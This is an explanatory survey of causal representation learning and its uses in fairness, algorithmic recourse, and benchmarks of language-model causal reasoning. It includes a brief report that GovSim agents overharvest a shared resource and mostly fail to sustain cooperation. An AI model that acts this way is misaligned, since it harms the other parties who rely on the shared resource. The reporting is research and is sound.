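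The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise a lucky run without labels. When they took the setting that scored best on one collection and used it on another, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model on the same measure in only 59.3% of trials. Models with higher scores did not reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples, although they cautioned that few of their models had separated the factors well. They recommended that researchers state what extra information or assumptions their methods rely on.

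### Two views of the same thing

Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues studied one kind of extra information, pairs of observations, in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021). A program makes an altered copy of a photograph, for example with different colours, and trains a network to give both images the same representation. The content is what stays the same between the two images, and the style is what changes. Under suitable conditions, the network learns all of the content and none of the style, but it does not separate the content into individual variables.

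Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, extended this to any number of views, each of which may depend on only some of the hidden variables. They proved that the information shared by any set of views can be learned up to a smooth invertible function. More views allow finer distinctions. If a camera responds to a lamp's colour and angle, and a second sensor responds only to the angle, the two share only information about the angle. But this approach can't separate two variables that always appear in the same views.

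### What interventions add

Environments can provide the missing information too, if they differ by interventions on the hidden variables. The main result is in von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, which puts no particular formula on either the mixing function or the causal mechanisms. It has one theorem for two hidden variables and another for any number. Both require the following:

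- The hidden variables are real numbers, and their structural causal model has no loops and has independent noise terms. They have no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies.
- The number of hidden variables is known.
- The mixing function is the same in all environments, adds no noise, and is invertible and smooth in both directions.
- Each intervention acts on one variable and is perfect, meaning that it removes all influence of that variable's causes. The other mechanisms stay the same.
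- In every environment, the joint density of the hidden variables is continuously differentiable and positive everywhere.

For any number of variables, the theorem also requires at least two environments per variable, each with a different perfect intervention on it. Researchers must know which environments intervene on the same variable, but not which variable it is. Finally, if p and q are the densities of the target variable under the two interventions, the slope of p(v)/q(v) must never be zero. Any solution that meets these conditions and reproduces the distribution of X in every environment has the right variables and graph, up to order and rescaling.

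A single pair of environments shows why. The ratio of an image's probability density in the first environment to its density in the second is p(v)/q(v), which depends only on the target variable v, because the mixing function and all the other mechanisms are the same in both environments and cancel. If the interventions draw v from Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, the logarithm of the ratio is ½ − v, so estimating the ratio recovers v up to rescaling. If the interventions left some influence from the variable's causes in place, the ratio could depend on those causes as well. The slope condition is needed because, if the interventions changed only the variance of a Gaussian with mean 0, the ratio would be the same at v and −v.

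With two variables, it is enough to have one perfect intervention on each and an environment known to have no intervention. Researchers need not know which intervention hit which variable. The slope condition above is replaced by one on the ratio of each variable's density under intervention to its normal density given its causes. The slope of this ratio with respect to that variable must never be zero. A second condition rules out coincidences. If the variables are numbered so that Z₂ does not cause Z₁, and r is the ratio for Z₂, then for some continuous function φ, the average of φ(r) must differ between the normal environment and the one with an intervention on Z₁. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that only mechanisms finely tuned to one another would violate this condition, which echoes the assumption of independent causal mechanisms.

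Perfect interventions on single variables are probably the hardest condition to meet, because someone has to take complete control of one hidden variable before knowing what the hidden variables are. Weaker interventions generally aren't enough. If they change only the independent noise terms, a model that treats those terms as the hidden variables can fit as well as the true one. The mixing must also be noise-free, which is unrealistic for any physical sensor. Ten variables need at least 20 suitable environments. The theorems also apply to complete distributions, which no finite dataset provides.

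Even a perfect solution leaves the variables' units unknown, so it can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that it does preserve the strength of each causal link, as defined by an information-based measure from earlier work by Janzing. Their main experiment was small, with two-dimensional data from 50 simulated systems that each had two hidden variables. In most cases the model with the correct graph and intervention targets fitted new data best, and only that model approximately recovered the variables.

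### A machine with known causes

Simulations that satisfy a method's assumptions can't show whether the method works when those assumptions fail. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, therefore built two computer-controlled devices whose physics they understand well. One is a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors, and the other is a light tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters, light sensors and a camera. The light tunnel has 41 variables besides its images, and a computer can set 32 of them. The chambers run experiments without supervision and can produce tens of thousands of images a day. Randomised experiments support the causal graph that comes with each device.

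The first trials used measured variables, and the results were mixed. Two causal discovery methods found the strong, roughly linear effects of the light source on the sensors but struggled with the filters' nonlinear effects. A third method, for time series, did about as well as random guessing in the wind tunnel, even though it was designed for that kind of data. An approach based on invariance did better. When Gamella and colleagues predicted a light reading, the model that used only its direct causes was the most stable across environments. Models with extra variables were more accurate on the original data but did worse after interventions on those variables, much as Peters's theory predicts.

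Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, then used the light tunnel to test methods that must find the variables themselves. The five hidden variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers chose these settings to suit each method's causal assumptions, so the only real-world part was the process that turned the settings into images and readings. That process is simple, and an ordinary network trained with the correct answers could reliably read all five settings from new images. The researchers also ran each method on a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

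They tested one method from each of three families:

- **Contrastive learning with interventions**, by Simon Buchholz, Schölkopf and colleagues, received 60,000 images from six environments. The average correlation between true and learned variables was 0.89 on the simulator and 0.29 on the real images. The learned graph had 2 errors on the simulator and an average of 7.6 on the real data.
- **The multi-view method** of Yao and colleagues recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors. It did not recover either filter angle from the camera and an angle sensor, even though the sensor's reading was almost identical to the angle.
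- **CITRIS**, a method for sequences with known interventions, failed on both kinds of data. Its average R² for matching each learned variable to the right setting was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on the simulator, where 1 is perfect.

The contrastive result is the most informative, because the same method succeeded once the researchers replaced the real process with a deterministic one. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, which the method's implementation assumes is absent. The other two failures are harder to interpret. Those methods also did badly on the simulator, and even after a large search over settings and help from the developers of the first two methods, the researchers could not rule out a poor choice of network or too little data.

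After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, the researchers revised the paper. They clarified that different settings do produce different images, which the theory requires, and corrected a statement about the score they had used for the multi-view method. They still concluded that none of the three methods consistently recovered the hidden variables. Success would have been weaker evidence about the methods than these failures are, because the tunnel is far simpler than a cell or a street scene.

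### Treatment effects without hand labelling

Locatello led a research team on causal representation learning at Amazon before moving to the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Some of his group's newer work doesn't try to recover all the hidden variables. For example, a biologist who films treated and untreated animals may only want to know whether the treatment changed their behaviour, and watching the videos is the most laborious part.

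In *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025) train a network on an experiment that people have already labelled and use its predictions to estimate the treatment effect in a new, unlabelled one. Even a highly accurate network can give a wrong estimate. Suppose treated and untreated ants both groom in 30% of video clips, and the network's only errors are mistaking a dye mark for grooming in 5% of the treated clips. With equal groups, the network is 97.5% accurate, but its predictions would show a treatment effect of five percentage points where there is none. Cadei and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the estimate is valid if the predictions are conditionally calibrated, meaning that their errors average out within the relevant groups. Their training method, Deconfounded Empirical Risk Minimization, constrains the network's representation so that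 this property carries over to the new experiment. They report the first valid causal inference on a scientific experiment with complex recordings and no human labels.

That method works only if researchers specify which outcome to look for. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to search for effects that nobody has specified. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts another network's internal activity, which is a list of numbers, into a much longer list, mostly zeros, from which it can rebuild the original. As *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) explains, the original numbers each mix several concepts, while the entries of the longer list correspond more closely to features that people can interpret. In a randomised trial, researchers can then compare each feature between the treated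 and untreated groups.

A naive comparison would produce many false discoveries. With 5,000 features and a 5% significance level, about 250 would look significant by chance. A stricter threshold reduces these chance findings, but if the treatment changes one behaviour that hundreds of features partly reflect, all of them may differ between the groups. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* introduces Neural Effect Search, a recursive procedure, to deal with both problems. It divides the data by the effects it has found before looking for more. After tests on partly simulated data, Mencattini and colleagues applied it to an ecology trial and reported the first successful unsupervised identification of a causal effect in a real scientific trial.

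Other researchers have published disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the tool may be weak for acting on known concepts but is well suited to discovering unknown ones, which is how Locatello's group uses it. Each method has had one success on a real experiment, which is little evidence of how often it will work. Locatello has taken up a residency on cell models with Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation.

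### Predicting untested gene combinations

In Zürich, von Kügelgen also worked on cells. Biologists can switch genes on or off and measure the result, but even 100 genes make 4,950 pairs, too many to test one by one. In *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025), von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues assume that each change, or perturbation, shifts a cell's hidden variables by a fixed amount and that these shifts add up. Changing genes 1 and 2 together then shifts the hidden variables by the sum of the two separate shifts, even if the resulting gene activity is not a simple sum.

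They prove that, with Gaussian hidden variables, noise-free invertible mixing and sufficiently varied perturbations, the data determine the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection. The 45-degree example had the same ambiguity, but here it doesn't change the predicted measurements, because rotating the hidden space rotates all the shifts with it. The guarantee covers new combinations of perturbations already seen, but predicting the effect of perturbing a gene that appears in none of the experiments would require other knowledge about that gene.

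Their network, the perturbation distribution autoencoder, encodes cells from one condition, subtracts that condition's shift, adds another's and decodes the result. Training makes the simulated cells resemble the real ones as a population, because measuring a cell destroys it, so no cell can be observed in both conditions. In low-noise simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the network clearly beat a linear regression that adds up effects directly in the measurements.

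The main test on real data used about 88,600 leukaemia cells with 236 perturbations, of which 131 changed two genes at once. The network predicted the effects of held-out pairs better than three earlier deep-learning methods, but only about as well as the linear regression. Trends were similar in a second dataset, of immune cells. The researchers call the findings "somewhat sobering" and suggest that noise in gene measurements may be a reason. They also note that studies in this field rarely include the regression, and recommend it as a standard baseline. On this evidence, a biologist with similar data should probably try the regression first.

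Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) focus on noise in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*. They assume that the mixing is linear and that the causal graph and the intervention targets are known. They then try to estimate the hidden variables accurately from a finite number of noisy measurements. Their method pulls each noisy value towards values that are common in the data. For example, if a hidden value comes from a standard Gaussian and the measurement adds noise of variance 1, the best estimate is half the measured value. The method uses data from all the environments together to learn how far to pull each value, and it uses the graph to simplify the calculation.

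They tested it on real measurements of 11 signalling proteins under nine conditions. They treated the protein values as hidden variables and mixed them artificially into 100 noisy measurements. The method recovered the protein values with about half the median error of principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data that uses no causal knowledge, but the simple baselines estimated the mixing function slightly better. A version of the method that ignored which intervention had produced which data was also competitive, so most of the gain on the proteins seems to have come from reducing noise. In fully simulated data, where the graph was exactly right and the interventions covered every variable, the causal information did improve the estimates.

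## What has the approach contributed to trustworthy AI?

Researchers in Tübingen also applied structural causal models to decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a university place. Such decisions raise two problems that depend on what causes what. A model can predict well and still treat a group unfairly, and a rejected applicant can't learn from its predictions alone what to do next.

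### Discrimination as a causal path

Many measures of fairness compare rates between groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires a decision to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as gender. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues argued that one can't tell from such comparisons whether a decision is discriminatory, and defined discrimination by the causal paths from the protected attribute to the decision.

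One of their examples is an old dispute about admissions at Berkeley. Women had a lower admission rate than men overall, but they had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for that, their rate was slightly higher than men's. To see how this can happen, suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another 20%, whatever their gender. If 80 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, 52 men and 28 women get in.

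In the causal graph, gender influences admission through the choice of department, and perhaps also directly. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if we accept the way gender influences it as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows runs from the protected attribute, here gender, to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. The graph doesn't determine which variables are resolving, so somebody who thinks the university steered women away from certain departments would not accept department choice as resolving, and would find discrimination in the same graph.

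Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can detect unresolved discrimination in general. In an extreme case, all women apply to one department and all men to the other. A lower admission rate for women could then come from a more selective department or from a committee that marks women down, and the data would be identical either way. The theorem depends on coincidences of this kind, which arise naturally when somebody designs a predictor. Under some conditions, however, data can show whether there is unresolved discrimination.

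A second definition concerns proxies, such as a name that reveals gender. It is hard to say what changing only a person's gender would mean, but anyone can change the name on an application. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to any value leaves the distribution of predictions the same. Deleting the proxy from the inputs may not achieve this. If a proxy P contributes 2P to another feature X, for example, a linear predictor that uses X needs P as an input too, so that it can use X − 2P and cancel the proxy's influence. The definition still allows the protected attribute to affect the prediction by other routes.

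*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) notes that both definitions need a valid causal graph. People who disagree about the graph may therefore reach different conclusions about fairness, but they can see which arrow they disagree about.

### What should a rejected applicant change?

Algorithmic recourse is advice on what to change in order to reverse an automated decision. Earlier methods usually assumed that each of a person's features could change without affecting the others. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), by Amir-Hossein Karimi, Schölkopf and Isabel Valera, instead treats each recommended action as an intervention in a structural causal model, which accounts for the action's effects on other features.

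Suppose a bank grants a loan if income + 2 × savings is at least 80, in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 reaches only 60. If savings stay at 10, the applicant needs an income of 60, a raise of 20. But if savings are a quarter of income, they grow with it. The requirement becomes 1.5 × income ≥ 80, so an income of about 53.3 is enough, a raise of about 13.3. Advice that ignores this causal link therefore overstates the raise the applicant needs.

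With an additive noise model, the calculation also accounts for how a person differs from the average. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 14 has saved 4 more than the equation predicts. The method infers this noise value, keeps it fixed, and recomputes savings for each possible income. The requirement is then 1.5 × income + 8 ≥ 80, so an income of 48 is enough.

This works only if the equations are right. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee that it will succeed without knowing the true structural equations. More data don't help, even from randomised experiments. To take a simpler example than theirs, suppose half of all people have high savings, whether or not they take a budgeting course. The course might affect nobody, or it might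 turn every low saver into a high saver and every high saver into a low one. A trial would find high savings in half of each group either way, but a low saver who needs high savings to get a loan should take the course only in the second case.

Karimi and colleagues followed their negative result with two methods that aim to recommend actions likely to succeed. Both assume a known causal graph and no hidden common causes. The first assumes additive Gaussian noise and averages over many possible equations, weighted by how well they fit the data. The second assumes nothing about the form of the equations and estimates how the action would affect people who resemble the applicant in everything the action cannot change. Both methods recommend an action only if the expected score exceeds the approval threshold by a safety margin.

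The researchers tested the methods on a simulated loan dataset with seven variables, whose true equations they knew, so they could check the advice. With a linear classifier, a method that fitted linear equations and treated them as exact gave advice that worked for 19% of applicants. The first probabilistic method reached 100% and the second 94%. Their advice also required more effort from applicants, averaging 18.0 and 23.7 on the study's scale, compared with 15.4 for the linear-equation method. With a random forest as the classifier, the linear-equation method worked 94% of the time, probably because the coarser search tended to overshoot the threshold. The comparison makes a good case for safety margins, but the researchers gave every method the correct causal graph, which a real bank would have to get from experts.

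### When people react to the model

This kind of advice assumes that the bank's model stays accurate while the applicant changes. If thousands of applicants learn the rule, the model may become less accurate. A higher income probably makes repayment more likely, but borrowing money from a relative on the day of the application improves only the figures the bank sees.

Krikamol Muandet, whose 2013 method made inputs from different environments look alike, now studies such reactions at CISPA. Interviewed for *Krikamol Muandet Successfully Completes His Tenure Review* (Theobald, 2026), he gives the example of a navigation app. If millions of drivers follow its advice to take the fastest route, the route becomes congested and the prediction is wrong. CISPA lists three themes for his group: prediction under distribution shift, causal inference, and the regulation of machine learning, including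 strategic manipulation. For the third, the group uses game theory and mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who pursue their own interests.

The first two themes meet in a 2026 paper whose title gives its thesis, *When Shift Happens - Confounding Is to Blame*. Confounding means that some variable influences both the input and the target. A small example shows how a hidden one can spoil a prediction rule. Let H be hidden, and let

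X = H + M and Y = X + H + N,

where M, N and H are independent and M has variance 1. The best linear rule for predicting Y from X multiplies X by 1 + Var(H)/(Var(H) + 1). If H has variance 1, the multiplier is 1.5. If its variance rises to 3, the multiplier is 1.75. The equations for X and Y have not changed, and X is a true cause of Y, yet the old rule no longer fits. This is the case that basic invariant causal prediction excludes by assumption, and it may be common in practice, since few datasets record everything that matters.

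By a rough count, about a third of Muandet's recent work is on causality. Of nine papers from 2024 to 2026 on Muandet's CISPA page, three have causal terms in their titles (confounding, causal effects and counterfactuals), and another concerns invariance. Several of the rest are about imprecise probability, which uses a set of distributions to express ignorance about which one is right.

### Causal questions for language models

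Zhijing Jin used causal graphs to write test questions for large language models. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at a conference in 2024, introduced a benchmark called Corr2Cause. Jin and colleagues generated every distinct causal graph with two to six variables, worked out which variables are correlated and which are independent in each, and grouped the graphs that imply the same pattern. Each question describes a pattern and proposes a causal claim, which is valid only if it holds in every graph in the group.

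An item built on their template might read as follows:

> A closed system has three variables, A, B and C. A correlates with C. B correlates with C. A is independent of B. Claim: A directly causes C.

The claim is valid because only A→C←B fits. If C caused A, or if A and B were linked through C in a chain, A and B would be correlated. If A and B were instead correlated but independent given C, three graphs would fit, and the claim would be invalid because it holds in only one of them.

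The 17 models tested in 2023 did poorly. The best had an F1 score of 33 out of 100 and GPT-4 had 29, compared with 20 for random guessing. Training on the questions raised one model's score to 95, but it had apparently learned the wording more than the logic, because its score fell to 55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims and to 68 when they renamed the variables.

Later models did much better. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, led five models through the steps of a standard causal discovery algorithm, and the improvement persisted after rewording and renaming. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave the same algorithm to models trained to reason at length. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 when one prompt described all the steps and 84 when each step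 had its own prompt. These scores show that a model can carry out a causal procedure it is given, which is a narrower skill than choosing the procedure.

Jin's other benchmark, CLadder (2023), also includes numbers in its questions. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts from a causal graph of yes-or-no variables. A program computes the answer, and templates turn the problem into everyday language. Some questions are about association, others about interventions or what would have happened otherwise. A typical question describes the graph, gives the chance of an outcome with and without a treatment, and asks whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely.

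### Do high scores show causal reasoning?

The strongest criticism of CLadder comes from Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026). In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, they generated 9,866 new questions with the original program. GPT-4 answered 71% correctly, and the best reasoning models of 2026 about 94%. They also trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features such as the length of the question, certain phrases, and the first two probabilities. It answered 87% correctly, although it can't process a causal graph.

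| Model | CLadder | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
| Random forest trained on CLadder | 86.8% | 79.1% |

CounterBench, in the last column, is a similar test of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Chance is 50%.

Part of the trouble is in CLadder's program. For one type of question, the correct answer is always that X does not affect Y. For many others, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to get the answer. When Clarke and colleagues removed the description of the graph and the background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by no more than 4.2 percentage points. When they also removed all the probabilities, the models still did better than chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced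 GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLadder data in training and learned its patterns. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that a high CLadder score doesn't show causal reasoning. If nothing confounds a treatment, the two probabilities give the answer, so a competent reasoner would often guess right without the graph. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models saw in training. Turning on reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's score from 81% to 95%, which remembered patterns alone don't easily explain. Oddly, every commercial model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scores at chance on CounterBench, while a random forest gets 79%. The models may lack the skill, or there may be a problem with the questions or the answer format.

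Newer tests avoid some of these problems by asking for a whole analysis. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a new causal model each time, writes a story around it, and gives an AI agent noisy data to analyse with code. The agent should decline to answer some questions because the effect can't be worked out from the data. Every AI model tested recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra was the best at deciding whether and how a question could be answered, passing 96% of such tasks on a realistic exam and 90% on a harder one.

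The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be determined when it could not. In one scenario, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and a hidden property of the soil influences both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy, which economists call an instrument, helps to estimate the effect of irrigation on erosion only under further assumptions, such as a linear relation, that the scenario doesn't provide. Even models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Their stated uncertainty was also too small, and GPT-6 Astra came fourth overall on the hard exam for that reason.

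Real studies are harder still for models. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions from published research and textbooks. A leading model chose the right general strategy for 81% of them but specified the full design correctly for only 38%. In *CauSciBench*, Jin and Schölkopf's own recent benchmark, models also did worse on real datasets, and their main difficulty was choosing a suitable method.

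*Causal AI Scientist*, a 2025 system by Vishal Verma and colleagues including Janzing, Schölkopf and Jin, addresses that bottleneck. A user supplies a dataset, a description of it and a question in ordinary language. A language model interprets these and follows a decision tree to select a method, and the system can correct its own errors. This design seems sensible because the decision tree provides expert knowledge about causal inference where language models are weakest.

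### Agents that share a resource

Jin's work on AI safety in Toronto is mostly separate from the department's approach to causality. The University of Toronto's *Zhijing Jin* profile lists two research topics, causal reasoning with language models and safety among multiple AI agents. The best-known study on the second topic is *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced a simulation called GovSim. In GovSim, five agents running the same language model draw on a common resource and can talk to one another.

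Suppose the resource is 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tonnes. The five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If they take 12 each, 40 tonnes remain and grow back to 80. After the next catch only 20 remain, which grow to 40, too little for everyone to take 12 in the third month. Each agent gains in the short run by taking more, so the group survives only if its members hold back.

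All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was key to success. Using an idea from moral philosophy called universalization, the researchers also tried telling agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. The reasoning, as described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), is that agents may fail to cooperate because they can't predict the long-term consequences of their actions.

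The models in that study are now old, but the problem remains. In March 2026 Jin presented newer work in Toronto. According to the talk's abstract in Jinesis AI Lab's *SRI Seminar Series*, agents with sophisticated reasoning often fail to sustain cooperation in many settings. Researchers have since studied the institutions around the agents. An April 2026 study by Ryan Faulkner, Jin and others examines groups with elected leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), from September, adds self-governance to a GovSim world.

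Corr2Cause, CLadder, *CauSciBench* and *Causal AI Scientist* all depend on the theory of causal graphs or causal inference. GovSim doesn't, and is linked to the Tübingen approach mainly through its researchers. They change one condition at a time and observe the effect, as most experimenters do.

Jin also leads EuroSafeAI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents interacting in markets, supply chains and critical services. Schölkopf was elected to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI in February 2026.
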